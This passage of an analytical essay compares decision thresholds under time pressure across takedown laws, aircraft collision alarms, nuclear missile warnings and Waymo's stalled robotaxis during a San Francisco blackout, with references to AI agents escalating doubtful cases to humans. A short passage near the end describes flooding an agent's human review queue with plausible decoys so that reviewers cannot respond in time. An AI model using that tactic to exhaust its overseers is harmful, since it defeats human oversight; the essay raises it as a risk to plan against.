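Other people's losses may justify quick removal too. Suppose that leaving a genuine image up costs the victim $50,000, and that removing a lawful one costs the poster and the readers $2,000. Removal is then right whenever more than 3.8% of requests are valid, and the actual share is probably higher. But counting these losses can also justify the $5 check. If the platform hides the image while an accurate reviewer examines it, the check saves more than it costs when more than one request in 400 is false. So the platform and the public may both favor removing first, but only the public gains from checking afterwards.

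Real platforms also care about their reputation and keeping users, and some fight orders in court. The American immunity covers only good-faith removals where the facts make it apparent that the content was published unlawfully, so a program that deletes everything without reviewing it might not qualify. Still, Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, concludes that the Act encourages a somewhat aggressive approach to removal.

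The incentive is stronger in India. CPJ, a press-freedom group, notes that a platform that misses the three-hour deadline risks losing its immunity from liability for users' posts. Removing material in compliance with the rules does not put that immunity at risk, according to Vikaspedia. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that about a billion people in India are online, so a large platform can hardly leave the country. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, expects platforms to remove lawful speech, particularly criticism of the government, without meaningful review.

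Under the European regulation, member states should design penalties that do not encourage platforms to remove material that isn't terrorist content. The regulation also allows fines for platforms that fail to restore material after a successful review. These provisions make a wrongful removal more expensive, but only if somebody challenges it.

### Demands that were mistaken or fraudulent

In April 2019, while the EU was still debating the one-hour rule, the Internet Archive, a digital library in California, said that a French police unit had reported more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda within about a week. The addresses included scholarly articles and the page for Project Gutenberg's collection of free books. Most of the reports arrived between midnight and 3:00 a.m. in California, when nobody was there to read them. The Archive said that a one-hour limit would force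 it to take pages down automatically and review them later.

The reports were non-binding requests, and the final regulation would have helped with some of them. An authority must now give reasons for each order, and an order to remove a whole library of classic novels would be a manifest error. The authority must also explain the procedure to a platform at least 12 hours before sending that platform its first order, except in an emergency. But a platform can only point out an error if a person or program notices it within the hour. Under the regulation, platforms that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content should be reachable at any time.

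Copyright law has a longer record of abuse. An American platform that promptly removes material after a copyright notice avoids liability for its users' infringement, so it has a similar reason to comply. In 2023 Google sued people it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web pages, many of which belonged to the senders' competitors. In 2022 Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown notices, described more than 30,000 notices whose senders had copied news articles to other websites, given the copies earlier dates and then accused the original publishers of copying.

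A platform that trusts the date on the copy makes the same kind of mistake as the readers of the old United story. It could instead check when a search engine or web archive first recorded each page, which takes seconds and does not depend on the sender.

YouTube's figures suggest that removal systems attract more abuse when anyone can use them. In the first half of 2021, abusive requests accounted for more than 8% of the videos that people asked it to remove through its public copyright form, compared with well below 1% for the tools it offers only to selected rights holders. The American Act's form for intimate images has to be open to everyone, because anyone can be a victim, so its rate of abuse may be closer to the public form's, though nobody has yet measured it. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online, which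 critics took as a sign that people might use it against content it wasn't meant to cover.

Official orders are rarer than the debate about them might suggest. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders from six member states under the terrorism regulation by the end of 2023. X reported receiving 72,703 legal demands to remove content worldwide in the first half of 2024 and acting on about 71% of them. Platforms do therefore refuse some demands, though these figures don't show how many refusals were right.

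Data on reversals are harder to interpret. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. Those removals enforced Meta's own rules, so the estimate doesn't show how often government orders are mistaken. A count of reversed orders would miss mistaken orders that nobody appealed. To find the true error rate, an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of removals.

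### Enforcement in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began enforcing the platforms' duties on 19 May 2026. It had written to remind major platforms of them eight days earlier, according to the National Law Review. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for making one. The duties apply to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

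The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The companies appeared to have no removal process, so no one had to judge a disputed image. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to complain if a platform had not removed an image or responded within 48 hours.

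That month, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act's criminal provisions. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum is three years per offence, so the sentence must reflect several offences. It is evidence that the harm is serious, but it does not show how well platforms handle removal requests.

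The FTC's website takes complaints about images that stay up, but offers nothing similar to people whose lawful images were taken down. The complaints may eventually show how often platforms miss valid requests, but not how often they comply with false ones.

### Steps short of deletion

A platform can often comply without deleting anything. An agent that receives an EU order could check the signature against the register, save a copy of the post, block the post for users in the EU and tell the poster. These steps don't need a human, so the agent could finish them within an hour, even at night. If the order looked doubtful, the agent could also ask a person to decide whether to challenge it, and that decision can wait until morning.

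Regional blocking works here because the order covers only EU member states. The post stays available elsewhere, which limits the damage if the order is wrong. But availability elsewhere helps little when the post is about local politics, since most of the people who need to see it live in the blocked region. CADE's *IFF raises concerns over social media takedowns* describes posts "withheld in India", some of them apparently satire or criticism of the government. The users who posted them received generic notices under a separate blocking law, often without a detailed explanation, which makes the blocking hard to contest.

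Under the EU regulation, the platform must keep the removed material for six months so that a court can examine it and the platform can restore it. The American Act has no such requirement. A platform that deletes an intimate image to be safe may destroy evidence against the person who published it. But someone could steal a stored copy, so the platform needs to restrict access tightly.

To appeal, the poster also has to know about the removal. EU platforms must make that information available to the poster, but an authority can forbid this for six weeks on public-security grounds and extend the ban by another six. American copyright law lets a poster send a counter-notice, after which the platform generally restores the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. It also makes people liable for knowingly false notices. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process includes neither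 protection.

Reducing a post's distribution is milder than blocking it. The platform stops recommending the post and disables sharing, but people with the link can still see it. This would not satisfy any of the three laws, which require removal or, in the EU and India, at least blocking. It can still help before a time limit expires, or when the police send an informal referral and leave the decision to the platform. If reduced distribution cuts views by 90%, a four-hour check exposes the post to about as many people as 24 minutes of normal distribution would. That may be acceptable for a doubtful political video, but showing an intimate image to even a few viewers can do serious harm, so it is better to hide the image completely during the check.

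### What restoration gives back

Restoring a post undoes the removal only if people still want to see it. Suppose a post gets half of its views in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. An hour after publication, it has had 11% of its views. If the platform removes it then and restores it six hours later, the post loses 45% of its total views. If it stays offline for a day, it loses 84%.

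An EU appeal can take even longer. If another member state issued the order, the poster or the platform has 48 hours to ask the authority in the platform's home country to review it. That authority then has 72 hours to decide whether the order seriously or manifestly breaks the rules. A post that returns after these five days has lost 89% of its audience, nearly all it had left. An order from the platform's own country gets no such review, so the poster must go to court or persuade the issuing authority to withdraw it.

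If the post reports a candidate's crime two days before an election, readers see it again only after they have voted. The platform could show the restored post as if it were new, and publicity about the removal might attract readers, but neither would change the votes already cast. Removing a fabricated story about a candidate is just as urgent, because a correction after the vote also comes too late. In both cases, waiting for the verdict settles the outcome before the verdict arrives, as it did for the payments agent at 14:05.

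A live warning can lose its value even faster. Suppose a resident films a river breaking its bank and tells the neighbours to leave. Someone reports the video as fake, and a program hides it for an hour as a precaution. By the time the video is restored, the road may be under water. A label with a link to the emergency services would be a better provisional step, because people can check the claim while leaving, and if it is false they lose an afternoon.

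Mistakenly removing an intimate image does little harm, since nobody needs to see it that day and restoring it undoes most of the damage, whereas the harm from mistakenly leaving it up may be irreversible because strangers can save the image and republish it for years. The right default is therefore to hide an intimate image first, but to leave election news or a live warning up, with a label, until there is good evidence against it. A legal order may override these defaults, but an ordinary complaint need not.

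### The Christchurch video

The case for short limits draws heavily on the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live and that none of them reported the video. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

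Someone had already put a copy on a file-sharing site. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of these during upload, but roughly 300,000 got through, an average of more than three a second. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct versions, because people had cropped or re-recorded the video to evade its filters. YouTube, where new copies arrived as fast as one a second, began letting its software remove suspected copies without waiting for human reviewers, and accepted that some legitimate videos would be removed too.

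These figures show how much harm a delay can do, but they are weaker evidence for the one-hour rule than its supporters suggest. Facebook removed the original well within an hour of the police call. The problem was the copies, and an EU order applies only to the web addresses it lists. No authority could have issued orders fast enough to cover three addresses a second. Hashing stopped most of the copies. In this method, software reduces an image or video to a short code and compares new uploads with it. The National Law Review notes that the FTC recommends the same method for intimate images. Hashing also multiplies mistakes, since one wrong entry in the list of codes can block a lawful video everywhere.

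### Who has already checked

Supporters of the EU rule argue that the first hours matter most, which eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, gives as the reason for the limit. When the rules took effect in 2022, the EU announcement *Security Union* added that victims and their families should not have to face the crimes again online, and pointed to safeguards against mistaken removals. Patryk Jaki, the law's main negotiator in the European Parliament, told EUbusiness (2021) that it balanced security with freedom of expression. India's government has made a more practical argument. According to a report cited by SabrangIndia, the government considers platforms technically able to act within minutes.

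Free-expression groups reply that nobody can judge a difficult post in the minutes a program takes to delete it. India's Internet Freedom Foundation, in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), said the new limits "eliminate any meaningful human review". The Supreme Court Observer's *Tick Tock Takedown* argues that a three-hour limit favours precautionary removals and arguably reverses an earlier Supreme Court ruling that required specific demands and judicial oversight before removal. In the United States, EFF warned before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed that 48 hours would rarely be enough to verify that an image was illegal.

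The best answer to these groups is that the platform may not need to judge the post, because an authority has already done so before the time limit starts. This argument works well for a careful, signed order that gives reasons. It does not apply to the American Act or to India's two-hour complaints, where the platform is the first to examine the claim. But wrongly hiding an image does the least harm in these cases, so short limits can still make sense as long as someone checks afterwards.

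The argument works better for some officials' orders than for others. The French police unit that reported Project Gutenberg was a genuine authority. An authentic order can also serve the sender's interests, and checking the signature cannot reveal this. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) criticises the government's Sahyog portal for letting several agencies and state governments issue takedown notices with little transparency and few safeguards. In the EU, an authority in another country can overturn a cross-border order within days. Indian officials review their own side's notices once a month, although platforms must obey them within about three hours.

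## Aircraft collision alerts and missile warnings

An airline pilot must follow the cockpit collision alarm's instructions within seconds, without first checking whether they are right. Officers who receive a missile warning must compare it with a second kind of sensor before anyone considers firing back. Both alarms are sometimes false and leave little time to respond. The rules differ because an unnecessary climb uses up some fuel and a few minutes, while nobody can recall a launched nuclear missile.

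### How the collision alarm works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an airliner that works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Each aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically, replies with its altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and the closing speed from the change in distance between replies. It then estimates

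τ = r / v,

where r is the distance, v is the closing speed and τ (tau) is the time until the two aircraft are closest.

Two airliners flying head-on approach each other at about 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at a distance of 12 nautical miles τ is 48 seconds. Slides by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, give the thresholds for TCAS alerts. When τ falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, a recorded voice announces "Traffic, traffic". The crew look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. At 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. It does this only if the aircraft are also close or converging in height and will not pass far enough apart sideways.

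The formula alone would miss slow approaches. An aircraft half a nautical mile away and closing at 20 knots is still 90 seconds off, but it is already dangerously near. TCAS therefore also reacts to any aircraft within a minimum distance.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Suppose the aircraft are at the same height and will meet in 25 seconds. Each crew takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 25 feet per second. If both obey, they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one obeys and the other stays level, they pass 500 feet apart. If one obeys and the other moves in the same direction, they are still at the same height when they meet.

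### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Russian Tupolev 154 passenger jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, and also an airliner on another workstation. His colleague was resting, a practice the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

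At 21:34:49 GMT the controller, who had noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, one crew member said "It says climb", and another replied "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew kept descending. TCAS does not send its orders to the ground, so the controller did not know about them, and he repeated his instruction.

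According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" at 21:35:19, but the controller did not react. The aircraft collided 13 seconds later at 34,890 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, records that all 71 people on board died.

The aircraft would probably have avoided each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

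The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international regulations were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. The BFU concluded that the only workable procedure is for a crew to obey the collision alert at once and tell the controller afterwards. Asking the controller first, or checking other instruments, could use up the time needed to avoid the collision.

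International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to an FAA booklet, TCAS version 7.1 is also better than earlier versions at reversing its orders when two aircraft both climb or both descend, as the Boeing and the Tupolev did. This gives a crew that follows TCAS some protection when the other crew does not.

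### False orders near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS orders although no other aircraft was in conflict with them. One crew got an alert at about 1,200 feet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The alerts were especially alarming because an army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport on 29 January, killing 67 people.

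Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the navy had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses. Cruz also said the FAA had warned them against it, Fortune (2025) reports. The Washington Examiner's *Congress reviews deadly DC midair collision* reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed at the hearing that anti-drone testing was the cause. According to FLYING, the Secret Service denied testing any such system in the Washington area on the day of the alerts.

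The most detailed public account comes from a 2025 letter by U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, who relayed an FAA briefing. In the first week of March, false alerts led to ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. The FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service anti-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits without notifying the FAA.

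That makes interference a well-supported explanation. In April, Larsen and Thompson asked whether the Secret Service had been testing the system or responding to a suspected drone, so this was still unclear then. The number of flights is also uncertain, though a Reuters story carried by Air Freight News puts it at a dozen or more.

The interference was apparently unintended, but someone could also produce false alerts on purpose. In January 2025, CISA (2025) announced an advisory on weaknesses in TCAS. According to a copy of the advisory published by Net Services Group (2025), forged radio signals could make nonexistent aircraft appear on a cockpit display and might trigger unwanted orders. Another weakness, in older transponders, could let an attacker switch off the orders, so a crew cannot take the absence of an order as proof of safety. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025) records that CISA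 knew of no attacks using these weaknesses, and that exploiting them would be complex and could not be done remotely.

### When a crew should stop obeying

The threshold from the payments example, F / (F + L), shows why pilots should obey despite such episodes. Suppose 1% of crews that ignored a genuine TCAS order would collide, and that a collision costs $2bn in lives and aircraft. Ignoring a genuine order then costs $20m on average (L). An unnecessary climb costs perhaps $5,000 (F), including the small risk of injuring a passenger or meeting another aircraft. The crew should obey if the chance that the order is genuine exceeds 0.025%, or about one in 4,000.

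A false order does more harm near a busy airport, because the crew may have to abandon a landing and climb into crowded airspace. If each false order costs $50,000, the threshold share of genuine orders rises to 0.25%, or about one in 400. A crew would need to see about 1,200 false orders in a row to be 95% confident that the share was that low, so ten in a row would not be enough.

If attackers forged orders, a smaller share of false ones could be enough to make obeying a mistake, because an attacker might send them when a climb is most dangerous. If each false order had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, it would cost $2m on average, and crews should obey only if more than one order in 11 was genuine.

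Leaving each crew to estimate these odds would repeat the problem at Überlingen, because the other aircraft's crew may be relying on them to obey. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to an order takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. Crews also have too little time to check an order, since asking a controller would use 40% of a 25-second warning if it took ten seconds.

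Officials who know about interference have better options than the crews. They can shut down the transmitter, stop approaches for a while or tell every crew in the area to set TCAS to traffic alerts only. That setting gives crews no orders, but other aircraft can still detect and avoid them. Everyone then knows which rule applies before an alert sounds. The manoeuvre itself is also easy to end, because TCAS announces when the conflict is over and the crews then return to their assigned heights.

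### Why missile warnings need two kinds of sensor

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how the American system worked at the time. Satellites first detected the heat of the rocket motors, and minutes later ground-based radars detected the missiles themselves.

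The sensors rely on different physics, so they tend to make different mistakes. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. A satellite that detects hot exhaust would not have made that error. Sunlight can cause a false alarm in a satellite's heat sensor, but radar does not detect sunlight.

The officers on duty needed this check often. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. If the threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers, which happened four times in that period. The last stage, a "missile attack conference" with the president, had never taken place.

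Suppose there are 100 warnings of possible threats a year and the chance of a surprise attack in a given year is one in 1,000. Then only one warning in 100,000 is genuine. If a display shows hundreds of missiles, and this is 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, the probability of an attack rises to about 1%.

Suppose the radars would show a real attack 99 times in 100 and would wrongly show one at that moment once in 1,000. If they confirm the warning, the probability of an attack rises from 1% to 91%. If they show nothing, it falls to 0.01%. These figures hold only if the two kinds of sensor fail independently and their data reach the officers by separate routes.

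### The training attack of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected the warnings in a bunker in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, its screens falsely showed a mass attack. The best account is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House papers that includes a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

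Brown wrote that someone or something had inadvertently fed a test attack into the live warning system. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and they started the procedures for a mass raid. But two other command posts also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute their officers noticed that it did not match the reported attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

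Officers declared the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Brown, or after eight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, though he also had that day's records.

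The training attack simulated both satellite and radar detections. An officer who looked only at NORAD's screen would have seen the two kinds of sensor agree, because one computer had produced all the data. News outlets can likewise seem to corroborate each other when they all repeat one source. The officers' separate connections to the sensors gave them an independent check.

After four months of tests, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, NORAD's commander wrote (Hartinger, 1980). He said the cause might have been human error, computer error or both, although popular accounts blame an employee who loaded the wrong tape. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16m, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

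### A faulty chip and the bombers

NORAD continuously sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time, screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Its duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and different command posts were getting different numbers. Within minutes, the command posts all concluded that the data were wrong, and the crews shut down their engines. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent to have started the engines, because the aircraft would have needed to escape quickly if the attack had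 been real.

The Department of Defense defended this policy, arguing that the bombers had to go to a higher alert on any missile warning, however unlikely it seemed. Starting the engines is a provisional action that keeps the bombers usable without committing anyone to an attack. But it can frighten the other side. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own. According to the National Security Archive, a defense official could not promise that such a chain reaction would not happen.

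Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was apparently a minute from calling the president during one of these alarms. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled that Brzezinski's assistant woke Brzezinski at 3:00 a.m. with a report of about 250 missiles, then one of 2,200. In a third call, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980, which fits the 3:00 a.m. call better.

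The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that such alarms could have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one at first looked as if it might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the false display and the real sensors would have seemed to agree. Checking a warning against a second sensor therefore makes a false alarm less likely but does not rule it out.

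### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the operators could not see any launch in the satellite's pictures, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

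Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists the reasons Petrov later gave for judging the alarm false. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, a real one would have involved many more missiles, and the new system was known for false alarms. According to *Nuclear false alarm* in Physics Today, ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, also showed nothing.

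Petrov's argument about numbers was reasonable that night, but it would have failed in November 1979, when the false warning showed an enormous attack. An officer who trusted only large warnings would have believed the training attack was real. Checking an independent sensor works for both large and small warnings.

Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis argues that Petrov's training required him to report an attack up the chain of command, and that war would have followed. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov.

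If Soviet leaders had believed the warning, they could have issued a "preliminary command", which would only have made it technically possible to transmit a launch order later. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order. Podvig's account is more convincing than Lewis's because it explains what each command post could do. But it relies largely on memoirs and interviews, since hardly any documents about Soviet accidents are available.

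### What it would take to launch

Suppose that launching missiles on a false warning starts a war that kills 200 million people, and that launching on a true warning, before the enemy's missiles land, saves 5 million people by destroying some of the weapons the enemy has kept in reserve. The threshold for launching is then a probability of 200 / 205, or 97.6%, that the warning is true.

| Action | Harm if the warning is false | Harm prevented if it is true | Probability needed |
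|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend on a TCAS order | $5,000 | $20m | 0.025% |
| The same near a busy airport | $50,000 | $20m | 0.25% |
| Start the bombers' engines | $1m | $5bn | 0.02% |
| Launch nuclear missiles | 200m deaths | 5m deaths | 97.6% |

When only the display shows a mass attack, the probability of a real attack is 1%, so the crews should start the engines but nobody should launch. If the radars then show nothing, the probability falls to 0.01% and the crews can shut the engines down. If the radars also show an attack, it rises to 91%, which is still too low for a launch because launching would lead to about 14 million more deaths on average than waiting.

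The result depends on how much a country loses by waiting. If an attack could destroy all of a country's weapons, its leaders would feel pressure to launch on a warning, and an enemy might be more tempted to attack. The Soviet Union reduced this pressure by building forces that could survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country with such forces can wait to retaliate until after the first explosions, when there is no longer any doubt that the attack is real.

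In the late 1970s, American planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was under way. The nuclear weapons expert Bruce Blair argued that this weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm an attack before responding. According to Gates, the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide. Russia has also stated in its published doctrine since 2020 that it may use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig notes that this statement may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and does not prove that Russia plans to respond that way.

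### Alarms that crews learn to ignore

Airliners also carry a terrain alarm, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of ground heights and sounds a "pull up" warning if a mountain is in the way. The position usually comes from satellite navigation. Near war zones, armed forces broadcast false navigation signals to mislead drones and missiles. This spoofing can make an airliner's calculated position wrong by hundreds of kilometres. As a result, crews have heard "pull up" warnings while cruising far above any mountain. The error can persist after the aircraft has left the area.

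Suppose one terrain alarm in 20 is normally genuine, and spoofing multiplies the false ones by 50, so that only about one in 950 is genuine. If ignoring a genuine alarm costs $50m on average and an unnecessary climb costs $5,000, crews should obey any alarm with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being genuine, so they should still obey these. But a pilot who has heard 20 false alarms on the same route may hesitate at the next one. If pilots obeyed only one alarm in 950, to match the share that are genuine, they would ignore 99.9% of the genuine ones.

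Switching off the alarm stops the distraction but also removes the protection, and the crew may forget to switch it back on before landing in the mountains. A better rule is to disregard the alarm when the aircraft is certainly at 35,000 feet, where it cannot hit a mountain, and to obey it near the ground. The crew can also check the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, without satellite navigation. A program could make the same check and, before the terrain alarm sounds, warn the crew that the satellite position is unreliable.

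Missile officers face a similar problem. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, all but one recognized the mistake and did not obey. The same scepticism towards a genuine order would have been dangerous.

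Hart and Goldwater asked whether American crews could have recognized a real attack that began with stray false data. An enemy might create such data deliberately. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor data before the bombers were alerted. This check prevents some unnecessary alerts but takes time that the crews would need in a real attack. NORAD also stopped using the attack format for its line tests, which removed a source of false alarms without slowing the response to a real attack.

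## Driverless cars waiting for human confirmation

A driverless taxi that is unsure whether to cross a junction can stop and request confirmation from a person, whereas a pilot has no time to consult anyone before obeying a collision alarm. Requesting confirmation works well as long as few cars do it at once. When a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stood in the road waiting for answers.

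The traffic lights really were dark, and the cars generally recognised this, but in some cases they needed a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

### The evening of the blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in order of arrival, but that a car may also ask remote staff for a "confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

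According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave in January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the first lights failed at about noon and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests rose far above normal. At about 17:55, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. Nine minutes before the suspension, the mayor had texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

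The city's account of the afternoon is worse. The head of its emergency department told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later reported in a filing that there were 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars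 stopped more than once.

Where the cars stopped matters more than the total. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

### How a queue outgrows its staff

Waymo's remote staff normally answer a car's question within seconds, and most of the time the car resolves it before they do, according to the company's letter in a collection published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That can be enough when the cars' questions are unrelated.

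Invented figures show how a team of reviewers that can handle normal demand can fall behind when traffic lights fail. If 800 cars each ask a question once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and chance alone will rarely push that above 25. Twenty reviewers who take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute, so they are often idle. If the lights then fail, and each car reaches a dark signal every eight minutes and asks about it, 100 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute.

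After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting. Even if no more arrive, the reviewers need another 15 minutes to clear them, and the last car in the queue waits that long. If requests instead return to the normal 13 a minute, clearing the queue takes about 22 minutes. Escalating to a human was worth $0.33m in the payments example, but with this queue it would be worth nothing, because the answer would come after the five-minute deadline.

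Stalled cars also create new requests for confirmation. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others and that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral. Suppose that while answers are slow, every two requests lead on average to one more, because waiting cars confuse the ones behind them. Thirty original requests a minute then become 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, or 60 a minute in all. The queue keeps growing, even though the reviewers could easily have answered the original 30.

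Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this calculation, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). But the timeline supports Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

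An attacker could cause the same overload on purpose by cutting the power or, with less effort, by sending a company's agents hundreds of doubtful messages that are just plausible enough to escalate. The thieves in the payments example need to keep the reviewers busy for only five minutes, which takes 200 decoys at 40 answers a minute. The decoys work even if the reviewers correctly reject every one, because each rejection takes 30 seconds of a reviewer's time.

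### Asking fewer questions

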